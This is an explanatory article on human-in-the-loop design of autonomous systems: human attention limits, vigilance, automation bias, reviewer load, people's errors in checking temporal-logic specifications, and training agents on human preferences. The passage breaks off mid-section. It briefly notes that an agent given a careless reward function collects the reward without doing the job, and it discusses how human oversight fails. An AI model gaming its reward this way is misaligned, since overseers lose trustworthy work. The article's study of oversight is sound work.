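# Human-in-the-loop design, specification and verification of autonomous systems, and the limits of human attention and response time

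## Where people sit in the loop, and how fast they can think and act

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without step-by-step instruction from a person. Examples include aircraft autopilots, self-driving cars, trading programs and software agents that write code. Human-in-the-loop design gives people a part in building and running such a system. They specify what it should do, judge whether it does it, and watch or approve its actions while it runs. These tasks depend on human attention, memory and reaction time. Psychologists have measured all three for decades, so designers know roughly how much they can ask of the person at the controls.

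### From specification to operation

Take a warehouse robot that carries shelves along aisles where people also walk. It must stop before it reaches a person.

That sentence is already a specification, which is a statement, in words, logic, cost functions or examples, of what a system must and must not do. It is a poor one because "reaches" could mean touching someone or coming within arm's length. An engineer might tighten it to say that the robot must stop at least half a metre from anyone standing in its path. People's role at this stage is to write the specification, and the machine will follow it as written.

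Validation is checking that the specification matches what people want. A robot that never leaves its charger obeys the tightened rule, a flaw that is easy to miss on paper. The rule is also impossible to obey when a worker steps out from behind a rack thirty centimetres ahead of a moving robot. Warehouse staff who watch simulated runs may notice both problems, and the engineer can then revise the rule and show them the new consequences. A specification loop is a repeated cycle of this kind, in which people's judgements of the consequences shape the next version.

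Verification is checking that the system meets its specification. Test rigs and proof tools do much of this work by searching for counterexamples, which are concrete behaviours that break the specification. A tool might find a run in which a fully loaded robot slides on a wet floor and stops twenty centimetres from someone's foot. A person still has to decide whether the brakes are too weak or the rule should have capped the speed on wet floors. Verification also cannot make up for careless validation, because a robot that never left its charger would pass every test.

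Then comes operation. The robot moves among people, and somebody in an office may be supervising it along with a dozen others.

### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when the system cannot proceed at a given step until a person acts. If the robot waits at every crossing for the supervisor to press a button, the supervisor is in the loop. Each crossing is then an approval gate, a point where the system pauses until a person approves or rejects its next action. A human is on the loop when the system acts by itself while a person watches and may intervene. In that case, the robot crosses without waiting for approval, and the supervisor has a camera feed and a stop button.

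A supervisor's absence is easier to notice at an approval gate, where the robot waits for permission and the warehouse loses some deliveries. A supervisor on the loop, who monitors the robot and can intervene, could step away every day for a year with no visible effect until the robot fails to detect a person.

Writers use these terms loosely. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) applies "human in the loop" to any automated process in which a human operator handles crucial supervision and exceptions, which would cover both warehouse arrangements. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the phrase to three traditions: aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack; and machine learning, where the person's responses train the system. The narrower sense is more useful for safety because it specifies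 what happens by default.

Engineers have an older term, human supervisory control, that covers most of this subject. Thomas Sheridan's definition, which Rahwan quotes, describes operators who are "intermittently programming and continually receiving information from a computer", while the computer runs the control loop that acts on the world. The warehouse supervisor fits this definition well because she sets routes in the morning and reads a status screen through the day, but never steers.

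Rahwan gives two reasons for having a human supervisor. She can spot misbehaviour and correct it, and the public can hold her accountable when the system does harm. But the second function does not depend on the first, so a supervisor can be blamed for a collision that no human could have prevented.

### Reaction time

Simple reaction time is the delay between one expected signal and one prepared response, such as pressing a key when a light comes on. In the laboratory it is about a quarter of a second, or a little less. When people must choose between two keys, one for each of two signals, they typically need 0.35 to 0.45 seconds.

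The British psychologist W. E. Hick published the classic account of this growth in 1952. Hick's law, in its common form, is

RT = a + b log₂(n + 1)

where RT is reaction time, n is the number of equally likely signals, a is the time that seeing and moving take regardless of choice, and b is the extra time for each bit of uncertainty (one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss). The added 1 stands for the possibility that no signal comes at all. Take a = 0.10 seconds and b = 0.15 seconds, which are plausible round values. One signal then gives 0.10 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.25 seconds. Three give 0.40, seven give 0.55 and fifteen give 0.70. Going from seven buttons to fifteen adds only 0.15 seconds, so a crowded control panel is a smaller problem for raw speed than one might fear.

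When the signals are not equally likely, a more general version of the law replaces the logarithm with the entropy, H = Σ pᵢ log₂(1/pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of each signal. Two equally likely signals carry an average of one bit. If one of them appears 99 times in 100, the average falls to about 0.08 bits, and the average response becomes very quick. But people respond more slowly to the rare signal, which in safety work is usually the one that matters. A supervisor who presses "continue" almost every time can therefore have a fast average reaction time and still be slow to respond when a different action is needed.

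Practice flattens the slope, and so does a natural match between signal and response, such as a light directly above its own key. The law fits badly when the set of signals is very large. More fundamentally, Hick's subjects were alert, knew every possible signal and had their fingers on the keys, so his law gives only a minimum response time. In a real emergency, most of the delay comes before the choice, while the person works out what is going on.

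### Memory and situation awareness

Working memory is the small store of information that a person can keep in mind and use at one time. George Miller estimated in 1956 that it holds about seven chunks, plus or minus two. A chunk is any group that a person treats as a single unit, such as the letters of a familiar word. Nelson Cowan reviewed the evidence in 2001 and put the figure nearer four chunks when the task prevents people from rehearsing or regrouping the material. Miller's figure includes the help that rehearsal and grouping give, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to.

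Either number is much smaller than the number of facts a supervisor has to track. If she oversees twelve robots, each with a position, a load and a destination, she has 36 facts to follow. She cannot hold them all in memory, so she must keep looking back at the screen. With experience, she may come to remember "the north aisle is jammed" as one chunk that replaces a dozen separate ones.

In *Ironies of Automation*, a much-cited analysis of industrial control rooms, Bainbridge (1983) wrote that a chemical plant operator keeps in mind the results of earlier predictions and decisions, ready for use in the next one, and very little raw data. She thought the kind of memory people use for telephone numbers was too simple a model of this. Operators need time to build up this knowledge, and those running manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for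 what the process was doing. Someone who must take over from an automatic system at a moment's notice has not had that time and acts on minimal information.

He lacks what is usually called situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* calls these three parts perception, comprehension and projection. A better camera helps only with perception. The supervisor may see robot 7 on her screen (perception) but not grasp that its forward sensor is dead (comprehension). Or she may grasp that but not foresee that the robot will meet a worker at the end of the aisle (projection).

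### Vigilance

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

Norman Mackworth's clock test imitated the sweep of a radar set. A pointer moved around a blank white face in regular steps, and observers watched for two hours, reporting each time it made an occasional double jump. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on tank crews and teams with similar work, reports that detection accuracy dropped by about 10 percent after the first half hour, then declined more slowly. This decline in detecting rare signals as a person keeps watching for them is called the vigilance decrement. Later experiments found that it is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes,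 and that at least half of it occurs in the first 15.

Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decrement in Mackworth's own experiments. Urging the observers to be especially attentive had no effect, which is a problem for safety procedures that consist mainly of telling people to stay alert.

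Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people make uncertain judgements, separates an observer's ability to tell signals from harmless events (sensitivity, written d′) from the observer's willingness to report one (the criterion). Sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the mean. Suppose that at the start of a watch an observer reports 84 percent of real signals and raises a false alarm on 16 percent of harmless events. Then d′ = 1 − (−1) = 2. An hour later the hit rate is down to 69 percent. If false alarms have also fallen, to 7 percent, then d′ = 0.5 − (−1.5), which is still 2: the observer sees as well as before and has grown more reluctant to speak up. If false alarms have stayed at 16 percent, d′ is 1.5, and the observer is telling signals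 apart less well.

Reviews in the 1970s found that a stricter criterion explained much or all of the decline in most experiments. A 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions, described by Klein and Feltmate, found some loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them. Critics have since replied that false alarms in many of these experiments were rare from the start. Once false alarms are near zero they cannot fall much further, so a stricter criterion lowers only the hits, and calculated sensitivity falls even if actual sensitivity has not. The observer may also have looked away or daydreamed for a while, which lowers hits and false alarms together. According to Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, some recent studies attribute the decline to a stricter criterion and such lapses, and find no reliable contribution from sensitivity.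 The cause matters to designers because clearer signals help a person who can no longer tell signals from noise, but do much less for someone who is reluctant to risk a false alarm or whose attention has wandered.

The vigilance decrement was first noticed among trained people doing real work, so it is hard to dismiss as a laboratory artefact. But laboratory results are mixed for more complex tasks. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports experiments in which observers watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours. They missed many signals throughout, but the decrement was small or absent. In another experiment, people who had practised until detection became automatic held steady for the whole session. Some studies of pilots and airport screeners likewise found a smaller decrement among experts, or none.

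However, the classic experiments presented about 30 signals an hour, while a warehouse supervisor may wait months for one that matters. Detection gets worse as signals get rarer, so the laboratory results may well overstate how well she would do, but nobody can measure a detection rate for an event that happens once a year. Bainbridge concluded from Mackworth's work that people cannot keep effective watch over a quiet display for more than about half an hour, and that monitoring for unlikely faults is therefore humanly impossible. A 10 percent drop in detection does not make monitoring impossible, but it is enough to rule out a safety case that relies on the supervisor catching every fault.

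### Automation bias, and the tasks that automation leaves behind

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes even when other evidence contradicts it. For example, a supervisor might trust a green light indicating a clear path even though the camera feed beside it shows a boot sticking out from behind a pallet. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows bad advice, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm.

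Trained operators sometimes act on false automated alerts and miss problems that automation fails to flag. In one simulator experiment, pilots received a false automated alert telling them to shut down an engine. All of them did, although they insisted in interviews that they would only have reduced its power to idle. In another experiment, experienced air traffic controllers used a device that warned of conflicts between aircraft. When the device missed a conflict, fewer controllers noticed it than when they had done the whole job manually. Simulators lack real passengers, and perhaps the pilots would have been slower to act in the air. Still, the pilots' actions contradicted their own accounts, which is a reason not to design a system around what operators say about how they check it.

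Mitchell and colleagues argue that software agents encourage the same bias, since users who face repeated permission prompts stop reading them closely (approval fatigue). They also cite anchoring, in which people agree with a machine's answer more often when they see it before forming their own. This is a position paper, and some of its evidence on agents comes from users' own reports, so its claims are better supported where they draw on older research on automation.

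Much of that older research goes back to Bainbridge. She argues, roughly, that designers regard operators as unreliable and automate whatever they can. This leaves operators with the tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that includes the hardest ones. In her account, operators must now monitor the system and take over when it fails, and the automation has made them less fit to do either.

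Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who takes over after years of monitoring may overshoot and send the process into oscillation. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and it develops only through use. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Operators also have to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

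Monitoring is no better, since the operator has to check the work of a computer that was installed because it does the job better than the operator. If the computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can, nobody can follow its decisions in real time, and the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Good automation can also hide a developing fault. For example, a robot's motor controller may compensate so smoothly for a dragging brake that the robot's speed looks normal until the brake fails. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the most spending on operator training.

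Her argument rests on a handful of early studies, and some of the evidence in her paper points against it. One of the experiments she cites found that people did better by hand when they had a single control loop to manage, but better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator, so automation can free up attention for the things that need it. Even so, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a 2012 retrospective, found that the same ironies remained although technology had become faster and more reliable, and that cloud computing had added new ones. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, apply the criticism to the discipline of human factors itself, whose standard remedies of training, procedures, design and more automation can enlarge the problem they are meant to solve.

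### The time budget

Two small calculations turn these limits into something that a designer can check. The first concerns a single emergency. A time budget is the time between the first sign of trouble and the last moment at which an action can still prevent harm. A person can help only if

noticing + understanding + deciding + acting ≤ time available

If the robot travels at 2 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is v²/2a = 4/4 = 1 metre. Its sensor has failed, a worker is standing 6 metres ahead, and the rule requires half a metre of clearance. The robot must therefore start braking at least 1.5 metres from the worker, which leaves 4.5 metres of travel, or 2.25 seconds.

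If the supervisor is on the loop and already looking at the right camera feed, she might take 0.5 seconds to notice the worker and 0.8 seconds to understand that the robot is not slowing. Choosing between "continue", "slow" and "stop" takes 0.4 seconds by the version of Hick's law above, and reaching the button takes another 0.3. The total is 2.0 seconds, so she presses the button in time, with a quarter of a second to spare.

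If she is looking at another feed for the first two seconds, the total is 4.0 seconds and the robot hits the worker before she touches the button. These stage times are illustrative, but an arrangement that works only when she is already watching the right screen is inadequate under any reasonable choice of times. The time budget should use the slow, distracted response, because that response is lost in an average.

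The designer can also increase the time budget by slowing the robot. Halving the speed to 1 metre per second shortens the stopping distance to 0.25 metres and leaves 5.25 metres of free travel. The budget more than doubles, to 5.25 seconds, which is enough for even the distracted supervisor to respond.

Bainbridge sorted failures in much the same way. When a process can safely run for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, the operator can shut it down manually. When a failure develops somewhat faster, the operator may be able to buy time with a heavily practised response. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever the cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant. The robot's emergency stop falls into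 this last group. It is a pre-authorised response, an action that people have approved in advance and a machine may take at once when stated conditions hold. People still decide when the robot should stop, but they do so months earlier, when they have time to think.

### Reviewer load

The second calculation is the reviewer's load over the whole working day, where load is arrivals per hour multiplied by handling time. Suppose the warehouse puts its supervisor in the loop and its robots send her 500 crossing requests a day, each needing one minute of proper attention. Over an eight-hour shift, 62.5 requests arrive each hour and require 62.5 minutes of work. The full day's requests take 500 minutes, or 8.3 hours, so she ends the shift 20 minutes behind even if she takes no breaks.

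The research on vigilance shows that unbroken attention is a bad assumption. If the reviewer can give careful attention for 45 minutes in each hour, she has 360 minutes in an eight-hour shift, enough to handle 360 requests properly at one minute each. That leaves 140 requests. The warehouse can hire a second reviewer, send her fewer requests, or let the queue grow. She can also get through all 500 by spending only 43 seconds on each, and nobody will notice, because the log will still show 500 human approvals. But her catch rate, the share of dangerous cases that a reviewer stops, may fall, and the log does not record that.

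Averages also don't show bunching. If 30 requests arrive evenly over ten minutes and she clears one a minute, twenty are still waiting at the end, and the last to arrive waits about twenty minutes. At an approval gate, the robots sit idle while they wait. If the messages are instead warnings about robots that are already moving, the wait reduces the time budget before she has noticed anything.

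## People checking formal specifications: the temporal logic experiments

A proof about a robot shows that a model of the robot, placed in a model of its surroundings, always meets the specification. If either model or the specification is wrong, the robot can be dangerous even when the proof is valid. Systems that people help to run need a model of the people as well. Proofs about aircraft collision avoidance, for example, have to assume how quickly a pilot responds. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, consider the human model much harder to build than the others because so much of human behaviour is hard to describe formally.

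A proof tool can handle verification, but people still have to do the validation, such as deciding whether half a metre of clearance is enough. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international list of AI safety research priorities, puts specification and validation under one heading and verification under another. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher quoted in *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), attributes most of the danger to the specification: "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements, not implementation errors".

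Many researchers in formal methods, the mathematical specification and proof of system behaviour, hoped that logic would make validation easier. A formula is short and has one exact meaning, so a person should be able to read it and judge whether it is right. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed people could interpret temporal logic, but none had tested the claim on anyone except its own authors.

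### One formula and what it allows

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for rules about quantities that change over time. It is built from comparisons, such as d > 0.5, and operators that specify when a comparison must hold. G[0,30], for "globally", means the comparison must hold at every moment from 0 to 30 seconds. F[0,30], for "finally", means it must hold at one or more moments in that period. STL also has "until", along with the ordinary "and" (∧) and "not" (¬).

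Suppose the warehouse wants a robot to take a shelf to the loading bay within half a minute without coming too close to anyone. Let d be its distance in metres from the nearest person and b its distance from the bay. An engineer writes

φ = G[0,30](d > 0.5) ∧ F[0,30](b < 1)

In plain words, the robot stays more than half a metre from everyone for 30 seconds and is within a metre of the bay at some point during that time.

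A robot could pass 0.4 metres from the bay at second 12, keep driving, and be blocking a fire exit at second 30, without ever coming closer than 0.7 metres to a person. This path satisfies φ because F requires only a single moment near the bay. The formula also places no limit on what the robot does at second 31.

In STL, robustness measures how comfortably a path satisfies a formula. Each comparison in the formula has a margin. G takes the smallest margin over its period, F takes the largest, and ∧ takes the smaller of its two sides. Here the margins are 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2 and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the robustness is 0.2. A positive value means the path satisfies the formula, and a value just above zero means it barely does.

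The engineer can repair the second half of φ by nesting one operator inside another: F[0,25] G[0,5](b < 1). The robot must now come within a metre of the bay at some moment in the first 25 seconds and stay there for five seconds. The new rule excludes the drive-past, but it is harder to read.

### Can people tell a good formula from a bad one?

Siu and colleagues asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a game of capture the flag played on a grid. The blue side had to reach a flag and carry it home while avoiding red opponents, who never moved. Most participants came from a pool of volunteers from the general public. The researchers also wrote to formal methods groups, and 13 participants rated themselves as familiar with the field. Each person saw 30 pairs of a starting map and a specification, and judged whether every plan that obeys the specification wins, some plan obeys it and loses,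 or no plan can obey it. Participants also rated their confidence and earned money for each right answer.

The specifications came in three formats: raw formulas, English text with indented blocks, and decision trees. Participants had practised on all three with feedback.

Participants were right 45 percent of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing at random among the three answers would have averaged 33 percent, but answering "valid" every time would have averaged 50 percent, because half of the specifications were valid.

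People preferred the English text, but format made no significant difference, so unfamiliar symbols cannot be the main problem. Neither the length of a specification nor its depth of nesting predicted errors significantly, so the results do not show that the difficulty comes from holding several nested conditions in working memory. There was a slight trend toward more errors with greater length and nesting, and all of the specifications were short (17 to 49 symbols), so longer ones could well be worse.

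People tended to err by approving invalid specifications. They were more often right than wrong when a specification was valid, but the reverse was true when it allowed a losing plan, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped checking once they had found one winning plan. In a safety check, wrongly rejecting a good rule only delays the project a little, so it is worse to approve a bad rule and let the robot act on it.

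Scores rose with familiarity with formal methods, but the correlation was only 0.28, and scores varied widely among the more familiar participants. These participants were also very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong, so their confidence was almost no help in judging their answers. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful.

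### Making people show their work

If people stop at the first winning plan, a procedure might make them look further. Hurley and colleagues, including Siu, borrowed a teaching method called active learning, in which students do something with the material instead of only reading it. They recruited 55 adults, again mostly from the general public. Each judged ten specifications for a simpler game, in which a blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary opponent. This time the only possible answers were valid and invalid.

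A control group answered without drawing anything. The other participants had to draw paths on the grid before answering. They drew three paths that obeyed the specification and won if their answer was "valid", or one that obeyed it and lost if their answer was "invalid". For some of them, a program checked each path and rejected any that broke the specification.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
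|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

All groups scored above the 50 percent expected from guessing, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Based on the reported spreads, drawing with feedback could plausibly have lowered accuracy by up to about 6 points or raised it by up to about 16, and even a 16-point gain would leave more than one answer in five wrong.

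The bias towards "valid" was not statistically significant this time. Overall accuracy was 65 percent, which is not comparable with the earlier 45 percent because this game was simpler and had one fewer answer to choose from. Confidence was again no guide to accuracy, since it did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers in any group.

The drawings help explain why the exercise did so little. A single losing path that obeys the specification proves it invalid, but three winning paths don't prove it valid, because a fourth might lose. Among people who drew without feedback, 34 percent of the paths broke the specification they were meant to illustrate. When the specification was invalid, wrong answers were accompanied by paths that obeyed it more often than right answers were. Apparently, some people drew three winning paths that obeyed the specification and concluded that it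 was valid, while others correctly judged it invalid from a losing path that it forbade.

One participant found a better approach: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." This person first looked for a way the robot could get tagged while following the rules, then checked that it could reach its goal. Both research groups wonder whether auditors, lawyers or others who look for loopholes for a living would do better than logicians, but neither tested this. The experiments also lasted a single session, whereas much of the evidence for active learning comes from courses of a semester or more.

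### Misreadings that recur

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied the mistakes people make when reading linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL is an older relative of STL that counts steps instead of seconds and uses true-or-false statements instead of measured quantities. The project began when two of the researchers attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

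They collected possible misconceptions from 90 students in an applied logic course, then tested three more groups: 57 students, 29 researchers who had used LTL before, and 11 students who reasoned aloud. Participants translated English into LTL and LTL into English, and judged whether a sequence of states satisfied a formula.

| Errors | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
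| Writing a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Explaining a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Judging one sequence against a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |

The bottom row counts only errors that fit an identified misconception.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always", the operator G. For example, an engineer who wants a robot to stop whenever a person is near might write "near ⇒ stop". Without G in front, the formula applies only to the first instant. If nobody is near the robot when it is switched on, the formula is satisfied whatever the robot does later. Verification won't catch this, since the weaker rule is easier to satisfy.

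People had trouble reading formulas that contain "until". In LTL, "horn until clear" requires the aisle to become clear eventually. Half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11 who reasoned aloud, showed signs of thinking that a horn that sounds forever would satisfy the formula. Others believed that the horn has to stop once the aisle is clear, which the formula does not require.

Four answers from researchers shared a subtler error. Asked to specify that a red light is on in exactly one state, the researchers wrote, in effect, "eventually red, and never red after that". A light that flashes six times and then stays off satisfies this formula, because "eventually" can refer to the last flash, whereas the researchers had assumed it meant the first.

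Some of these mistakes come from the words that language designers choose. One version of LTL used "after" to mean "in the next state", but students put it between two clauses, as in English, and wrote formulas that were legal but wrong. The board of Alloy, an affected modelling tool, agreed to change its syntax so that this mistake would produce an error message.

### Finding the rule by asking about examples

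People can help specify a system without seeing any logic. A tool drafts several candidate rules, finds a behaviour that some of them allow and others forbid, and asks the user whether that behaviour is acceptable. It then discards every candidate that conflicts with the answer.

Take three candidates for the robot's delivery:

- A: F[0,30](b < 1), the robot visits the bay.
- B: F[0,25] G[0,5](b < 1), it stays there for five seconds.
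- C: G[25,30](b < 1), it is there for the last five seconds.

To separate A from B, the tool searches for a path that satisfies A ∧ ¬B. It finds the drive-past and shows it to the warehouse manager as an animation. She rejects it, which eliminates A. The tool then searches for a path that satisfies B ∧ ¬C and finds a robot that waits at the bay from second 10 to second 16 and is back at its charger by second 30. She accepts this path, which eliminates C and leaves B as the specification, and she has not had to read any of the formulas.

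A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so k answers can separate at most 2ᵏ of them. Singling out one of N candidates therefore takes at least log₂ N answers, rounded up:

- 8 candidates need 3 answers.
- 1,000 need 10.
- 1,000,000 need 20.

A manager could give 20 answers in a morning, but the minimum assumes that each question splits the remaining candidates evenly. If each question eliminates only a tenth of them, narrowing 1,000 candidates to one takes about 66 answers.

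Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, built this idea into a programming tool called TiCoder, first described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022). A programmer describes a function in English. A language model then writes several candidate programs and several tests, each consisting of an input and an expected output. TiCoder runs every test on every program and scores each test as

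s = min(p, f) / max(p, f)

where p is the number of programs that pass the test and f the number that fail. An even split scores 1, and a split of nine to one scores 0.11. The programmer sees the test with the highest score and marks it as right, wrong or undefined. TiCoder discards the programs that disagree and moves on to the next test. The approved tests are a partial specification, and the programmer can keep them to check later versions of the code.

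In the user study, 15 programmers, six from industry and nine from academia, did three short tasks. (A later summary by one of the researchers calls them all professional developers.) In each task, they had to find the one correct program among five. Without TiCoder, they succeeded 40 percent of the time. When they first marked two tests as right or wrong, they succeeded 84 percent of the time, took no longer, and reported a mental load of 28 instead of 45 on a 100-point scale. When they had to supply the expected output themselves, they succeeded 64 percent of the time, which was not significantly better than without TiCoder.

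Marking the tests correctly left three or four programs instead of five, so even a random guess would have been right 25 to 33 percent of the time, up from 20 percent. This accounts for only a small part of the gain. A larger reservation is that the researchers chose tasks for which useful tests existed and made sure one of the five programs was correct, neither of which a real user can count on.

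### What one wrong answer does

Suppose the animation of the drive-past ends just as the robot reaches the bay, and the manager approves it. Her answer eliminates B and C, leaving only A, so the loop stops and returns the faulty rule with a record of human approval. In a longer loop, the right rule would remain eliminated even if she answered every later question correctly.

The risk of at least one wrong answer grows with the number of questions. If each answer is right with probability q, independently of the others, then k answers are all right with probability qᵏ. The error rates that Greenman and colleagues found for judging sequences can serve as rough stand-ins for 1 − q. Ten answers would all be right 74 percent of the time at the researchers' error rate of 3 percent, but only 28 percent of the time at the larger student group's rate of 12 percent.

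Asking three people each question and taking the majority answer cuts a 12 percent error rate to about 4 percent, and raises the chance of ten correct results from 28 to 67 percent. But it takes thirty answers instead of ten, and it works only if people make different mistakes. In the TiCoder study, participants sometimes made the same one. One task was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6 the right answer is 0, but half of those who had to supply the output wrote 3, so a majority vote among such people would be wrong about half the time.

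Fakhoury and colleagues regard the option to skip a question as essential, since a forced guess can eliminate every correct program. A tool could tolerate wrong answers by lowering a program's score when an answer contradicts it, instead of eliminating the program. Methods that learn a reward from human comparisons allow for error in roughly this way. Their large-scale test of TiCoder avoided the problem by using the known correct program in place of a human user. With these error-free answers, the share of tasks for which the top-ranked program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points within five questions.

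### Specifications drafted by language models

Language models can now write both the programs and the formulas. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that models that translate English requirements into STL make errors and need accurate human supervision. Such supervision is likely to be difficult, given how people performed on much simpler formulas. The paper's method checks only whether a set of STL requirements is consistent, meaning that at least one behaviour can satisfy all of them. This would catch a pair of rules that required the robot to reach the bay within 10 seconds and to stay on its charger for 15, but it would not catch φ, because φ is consistent.

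Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, argues that checking such drafts is now the main obstacle to reliable AI-written software, because programmers increasingly accept code without reading it. If a user asks a model for a program that removes duplicates from a list, the program will probably turn 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 into 1, 2, 3, 4. A user who wanted every repeated number gone would expect 1, 3, 4. Either result is correct under some specification, and only the user can settle which one was meant.

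He proposes two automatic measures to reduce the user's work. A specification is sound, relative to a set of tests, if it accepts every correct output. Its completeness is the share of deliberately corrupted outputs that it rejects. In one example, GPT-4 wrote a specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof tool, for a function that finds the elements two lists share. The specification required that every element of the result appear in both lists and that the result contain no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong".

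For the lists 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the correct result is 2, 3. Of four corrupted results (an empty list; 2 alone; 2, 3, 3; and 5), the specification rejects only the last two, so its completeness on this small sample is 50 percent. A program that always returned an empty list could be fully proved to meet the specification. Requiring that an element appear in the result if and only if it appears in both lists fixes this and raises the score to 100 percent. The experts' oversight resembles the bias in the capture-the-flag study, in that the specification's requirements were all correct but didn't rule out some wrong results.

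These measures still require correct outputs that a person has supplied or approved. The corruptions also have to resemble mistakes that people and models make. Lahiri acknowledges that most results so far concern small, self-contained functions, and that it is unclear what such a specification would look like for software that reacts to events as they arrive.

### Is an example easier to judge than a formula?

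The table of LTL errors suggests that judging single sequences is easier than translating, since both students and researchers made fewer errors on sequences. But judging a sequence is a yes-or-no question, so a blind guess is right half the time, while a guessed translation is almost never right. If every student who did not know the answer guessed, their 12 percent error rate on sequences would mean that they did not know about a quarter of the answers, which is close to their error rate when explaining formulas in English. This correction is probably too large, because people with a misconception tend to be consistently wrong. Even with it, the researchers did better on sequences than on translations.

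Those participants also had to read a formula to judge the sequence. TiCoder's users didn't have to, so they give better evidence. In one task, both tests they saw were wrong, and everyone who only had to mark the tests rejected both, so they weren't simply agreeing with the tool. In the missing-number task, everyone who saw the correct output, 0, accepted it, but Fakhoury and colleagues caution that people might also have accepted 3 if the tool had proposed it. Their study also made its comparison with reading code, not reading formulas. None of these experiments gave the same people a formula and a set of examples for the same purpose and measured which they judged better.

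Judging examples is also an easier task than judging a whole specification. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the LTL data, they pointed out that those participants had judged one sequence at a time, while their own had to consider every plan a specification allowed. Correctly approving ten animations doesn't show that an eleventh would be acceptable. The value of examples therefore depends on who chooses them. People who drew their own paths gained little or nothing, whereas TiCoder picked the cases on which its candidates differed. Hurley and colleagues similarly suggest that a tool could use robustness to select varied paths that only just satisfy the specification and show them to people.

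Even then, the search covers only differences that the tool can express. Candidates A, B and C all concern the robot's distance from the bay, not whether it puts the shelf down. A robot that waits at the bay for five seconds and then carries the shelf away satisfies the winning rule, and the manager will discover this only if she notices the shelf in an animation meant to show something else.

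## Teaching an agent by human judgement: the 2017 experiments and what followed

A tool can ask people about examples only if it has candidate rules to choose between, and for many tasks nobody can write even one. Most people recognise a good backflip, but few could define one by joint angles and speeds. In 2017, two research groups used human judgement directly to train agents. One group asked people which of two behaviours they preferred. The other had a person stop the agent whenever it was about to do something unacceptable.

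Both used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to collect more. The reward function, which computes that number, is a specification. If it is written carelessly, it fails much as the warehouse rule did, because the agent collects the reward without doing the job.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the hand-written reward function with one fitted to people's choices. Three processes run side by side:

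1. The agent acts in a simulation and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much predicted reward as possible.
2. The system picks pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long. A person says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that she cannot compare them.
3. A neural network called the reward model adjusts its predictions to fit all the comparisons so far. Those predictions are the agent's reward in step 1.

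The reward model assigns a score to each moment of a clip. If R_A and R_B are the total scores of clips A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

Suppose clip A shows the warehouse robot slowing down for a worker and clip B shows it brushing past him. If their current scores are 2 and 1, the formula puts the chance that the manager chooses A at 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 73 percent. Training moves the scores slightly further apart if she chooses A, and closer together by a larger amount if she chooses B, because the model had given B only a 27 percent chance. Chess ratings work on the same principle, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

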